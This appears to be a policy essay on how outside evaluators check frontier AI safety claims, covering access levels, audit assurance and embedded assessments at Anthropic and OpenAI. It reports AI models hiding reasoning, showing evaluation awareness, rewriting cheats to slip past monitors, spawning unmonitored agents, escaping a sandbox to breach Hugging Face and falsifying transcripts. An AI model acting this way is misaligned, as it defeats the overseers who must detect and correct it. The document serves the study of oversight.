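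Anthropic could do without mechanistic evidence because Opus 4 was bad at concealment. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without being caught while doing an ordinary one. When it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. A model like that would struggle to fake good behaviour across hundreds of varied scenarios.

This argument works well for Opus 4 but gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments, and that tools that examine model internals could then offer firmer assurance. It also left Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 out of the report's conclusions. Both had shown awareness of being evaluated, which the company called a warning sign. The claim about concealment would be harder to defend today because models can now do much more reasoning without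 writing it down.

Anthropic used evidence from models' internals more in later assessments, where it had the unusual role of weakening the case for release. The evidence cast doubt on Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, and often linked Claude Mythos 5.2's choices to its awareness that it was being tested. Without these findings, the case for release would have looked stronger than it should have.

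Most of the arguments that the company's August 2026 risk report makes against hidden misalignment do not rely on evidence about the models' internals. Internal findings could matter to the assessment of the models' alignment, but a reader who rejected them would still have the assessment's behavioural results.

Some of Anthropic's other 2026 evidence concerns monitors that read what a model writes and does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the company tested its training monitors on known ways of cheating and reliably detected about 90% of them. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite its cheating, a condition Anthropic considers unrealistically hard, about 40% of the cheats fell below the severity threshold. The company also found that an error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning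 in 8% of training episodes. Such an error can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

OpenAI seems to have turned to internal methods mainly to explain failures and debug training. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability company, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches in summer 2026. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases allow internal evidence but do not require it. Google DeepMind has published careful comparisons of internal methods, but a study of how well a probe works does not show that a release decision depended on one.

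### What the reviewers of the Opus 4 report could see

Two groups reviewed the Opus 4 report: an internal Anthropic team whose job is to challenge the company's alignment claims, and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, both groups saw evidence that the public did not. Both agreed with the report's assessment of the overall level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

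METR's questions also exposed a problem in training. Anthropic's training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which the company had already been relying on as evidence. Staff had misunderstood one another about this training, and Anthropic says this became clear only when METR asked. The company moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and the work with METR sped up some of the changes.

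Outsiders effectively challenged a safety argument by asking how the company had trained the model, without needing its activations. But if the argument had depended on a probe, METR would have needed some way to check the probe.

### What different levels of access allow

A developer might report that suppressing a certain direction in a model's activations makes the model misbehave more often. An outsider who can only send the model messages cannot repeat the experiment. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such "black-box" access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

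Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) draw on that argument in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They point out that evaluators cannot efficiently sample the vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend on how they prompt the model. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. By altering activations in models with public weights, researchers have found harmful behaviour that they missed when they only varied the prompts.

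They distinguish three depths of access, and each allows an outsider to check different mechanistic evidence:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What mechanistic evidence the evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including written reasoning | None directly |
| Grey-box | Also train the model on chosen data, and see output probabilities and some activations | The scores of a linear probe |
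| White-box | Also see and change any activation | Activation patching, steering and ablation |

Charnock and colleagues then combine depth of access with information and time to define three access levels. Level 1 is black-box and might suit a minor update. Level 2 is grey-box and might suit a significant jump in capability. Level 3 is white-box and might suit a very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. Their grey-box category includes activations, but their list for Level 2 leaves them out. An evaluator with only the access listed for Level 2 could not rerun a probe, so checking almost any mechanistic evidence would require Level 3 access.

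They think developers could already provide Level 2. Level 3 was more experimental, and they wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a model with private weights. One reason is security, because someone with a model's activations may be able to reconstruct parts of its design, or even its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, where evaluators can send instructions, or by having evaluators work on site.

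Time is also a constraint. All three levels call for at least 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at OpenAI needed about a day to explain each small circuit in a model they had built to be readable. In a week with a much larger, denser model, evaluators could rerun a few of the developer's experiments but would have little time to look for a different explanation.

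Even with white-box access, outsiders could not repeat an analysis that uses a sparse autoencoder without the developer's feature dictionary, prompts and settings. Mahale found that those settings can change the conclusion, so a fair check would let outsiders vary them as well as repeat the original analysis.

### How much an audit can assure

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. Internal evidence plays a larger part at higher levels:

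| Level | Typical length | Access to the model's internals | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Little beyond output scores | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access, used for example to investigate sandbagging | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with comprehensive interpretability research | Possibly early 2027 |
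| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, with records that reveal tampering | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top levels could cost several million dollars a year.

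The levels mostly measure how much an auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-4, they could detect even a well-funded attempt to deceive them. But an honest company can still be wrong about its model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this by listing unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the things an AAL-3 audit may miss.

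This matters when a developer claims that a model lacks a fault. An auditor with full access could confirm that the developer ran a probe correctly on the released model and that the probe found nothing. A reviewer would still have to ask how often the probe misses known faults, because the assurance level does not cover that.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In 2026, some evaluators began working inside AI companies instead of testing finished models from outside. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitors ignored it. Agents could also start other agents that nobody was monitoring. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge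 of Anthropic's infrastructure.

That summer, OpenAI models being tested internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating but could not question the model involved.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Behaviour can also change during training. Charnock and colleagues report that written signs of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3 rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A worrying tendency might also become visible partway through training and then seem to disappear if the model stops writing it down. An outsider who could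 compare activations from before and after such a change might learn whether the tendency had gone or only its visible signs.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

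Only Goodfire's assessment centres on the model's internals. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse them using the company's own platform. The main aims are to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This could help OpenAI build safer models, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

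The other three will mostly examine behaviour, training and monitoring:

- **Apollo Research** will spend its four months testing its claims about subversion. OpenAI will provide versions of models saved during training, relevant training data and records from its monitoring systems.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
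- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It can use a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning, and it can see some of the company's safety-case documents.

These arrangements do not rule out white-box work by the other three. But the detailed plan for embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues proposed in September also puts little emphasis on internals. Their examples of what evaluators should see when assessing alignment include training tasks, saved versions of the model and its written reasoning, but not activations. They do recommend giving evaluators the same access as senior alignment researchers, which could cover activations if those researchers use them.

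### Who controls what the public learns

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI has some control over their contents. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can say how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

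Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The public will therefore see results only for released models, even though problems can arise long before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

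Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

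OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the company deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but agrees that it has not kept its promise. Both points seem fair. The missing access to staff may matter more for mechanistic evidence than it seems, because the researcher who built a probe is often the one who knows where it fails.

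### Can anyone but a specialist follow the evidence?

A board member or judge can read a transcript in which an AI agent deletes a company's backups and understand what went wrong. If researchers instead report that a deception feature was active while the agent worked, the same person has to trust the researchers about what the feature represents and whether it affected the agent's actions. Brundage and colleagues say more generally that many details relevant to audits need expert interpretation even when a company discloses them.

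The pneumonia graphs avoided this problem because they used terms that doctors already knew. With a language model, the people who can analyse a circuit often don't know the subject. An interpretability researcher might find a feature for "patient already under specialist care" and see nothing strange in it, while the doctor who would recognise the danger never sees the feature.

Large amounts of behavioural evidence can also be hard to follow. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the analysis cost about $400,000. The records were also incomplete, and the models had learned to falsify the commands and outputs in their transcripts. Charnock and colleagues report that these techniques affected about 7% of the transcripts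 reviewed. Those transcripts would have been easy to understand but misleading.

Sonnet 4.5's 0% result was easy to understand but misleading. The internal experiment that revealed this was easier for a layperson to follow than most mechanistic evidence, because it changed the model's visible behaviour.

Developers could make other mechanistic evidence easier to check by reporting how the method performs on cases with known answers. A company director who does not know how a probe works can understand that it flagged 16 of 20 models with planted faults and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 normal ones. Specialists would still have to judge whether the planted faults resemble real ones, and the director would need to hear from specialists who disagree.

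### Expertise, independence and the power to force change

Bank supervisors would ask whether these arrangements amount to effective challenge. OpenAI's four assessors have strong expertise, but only one of them, Goodfire, has the job of analysing internals. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several organisations to work in each company and publish their disagreements. If only Goodfire studies the activations, no other organisation can publish a different interpretation of them.

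Independence is a bigger problem for internal evidence than for the other assessments, because Goodfire, the assessor with the most to say about internals, has the most complicated ties to the companies involved. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only costs such as computing and workspace. Goodfire sells interpretability software, and OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The Information also describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which counts somewhat in its favour.

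The assessors' power to force change is the weakest part of these arrangements. None of the published terms gives an assessor the right to delay or stop a release. If Transluce has a dispute about its access, it can go to executives and then to the board committee, and the assessors can embarrass the company by publishing. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation and give them direct contact with boards, but not a veto. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions.

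Outsiders can sometimes persuade a company to make changes, as METR did with Anthropic's training, but Anthropic made those changes voluntarily. To add pressure, Charnock and colleagues suggest making a named senior employee accountable for responding, having the company publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, and sending serious unresolved concerns to the board. As the practice matures, they would add a government body for the worst cases. A bank's validators already have similar backing, because supervisors can act against unsafe practices.

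### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models and to give those evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not spell out what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least black-box access, including to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. On their reading, companies may also provide activations to reduce the risk of undetected sandbagging, but this would go beyond the current state of the art. They accept that others could read the code differently. If white-box evaluations become common, "appropriate" access could come to mean more than it does now.

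A developer can comply with California's SB-53 without any mechanistic evidence. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checking. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. A developer whose framework relies only on behavioural evidence could probably pass that audit without anyone having looked inside the model.
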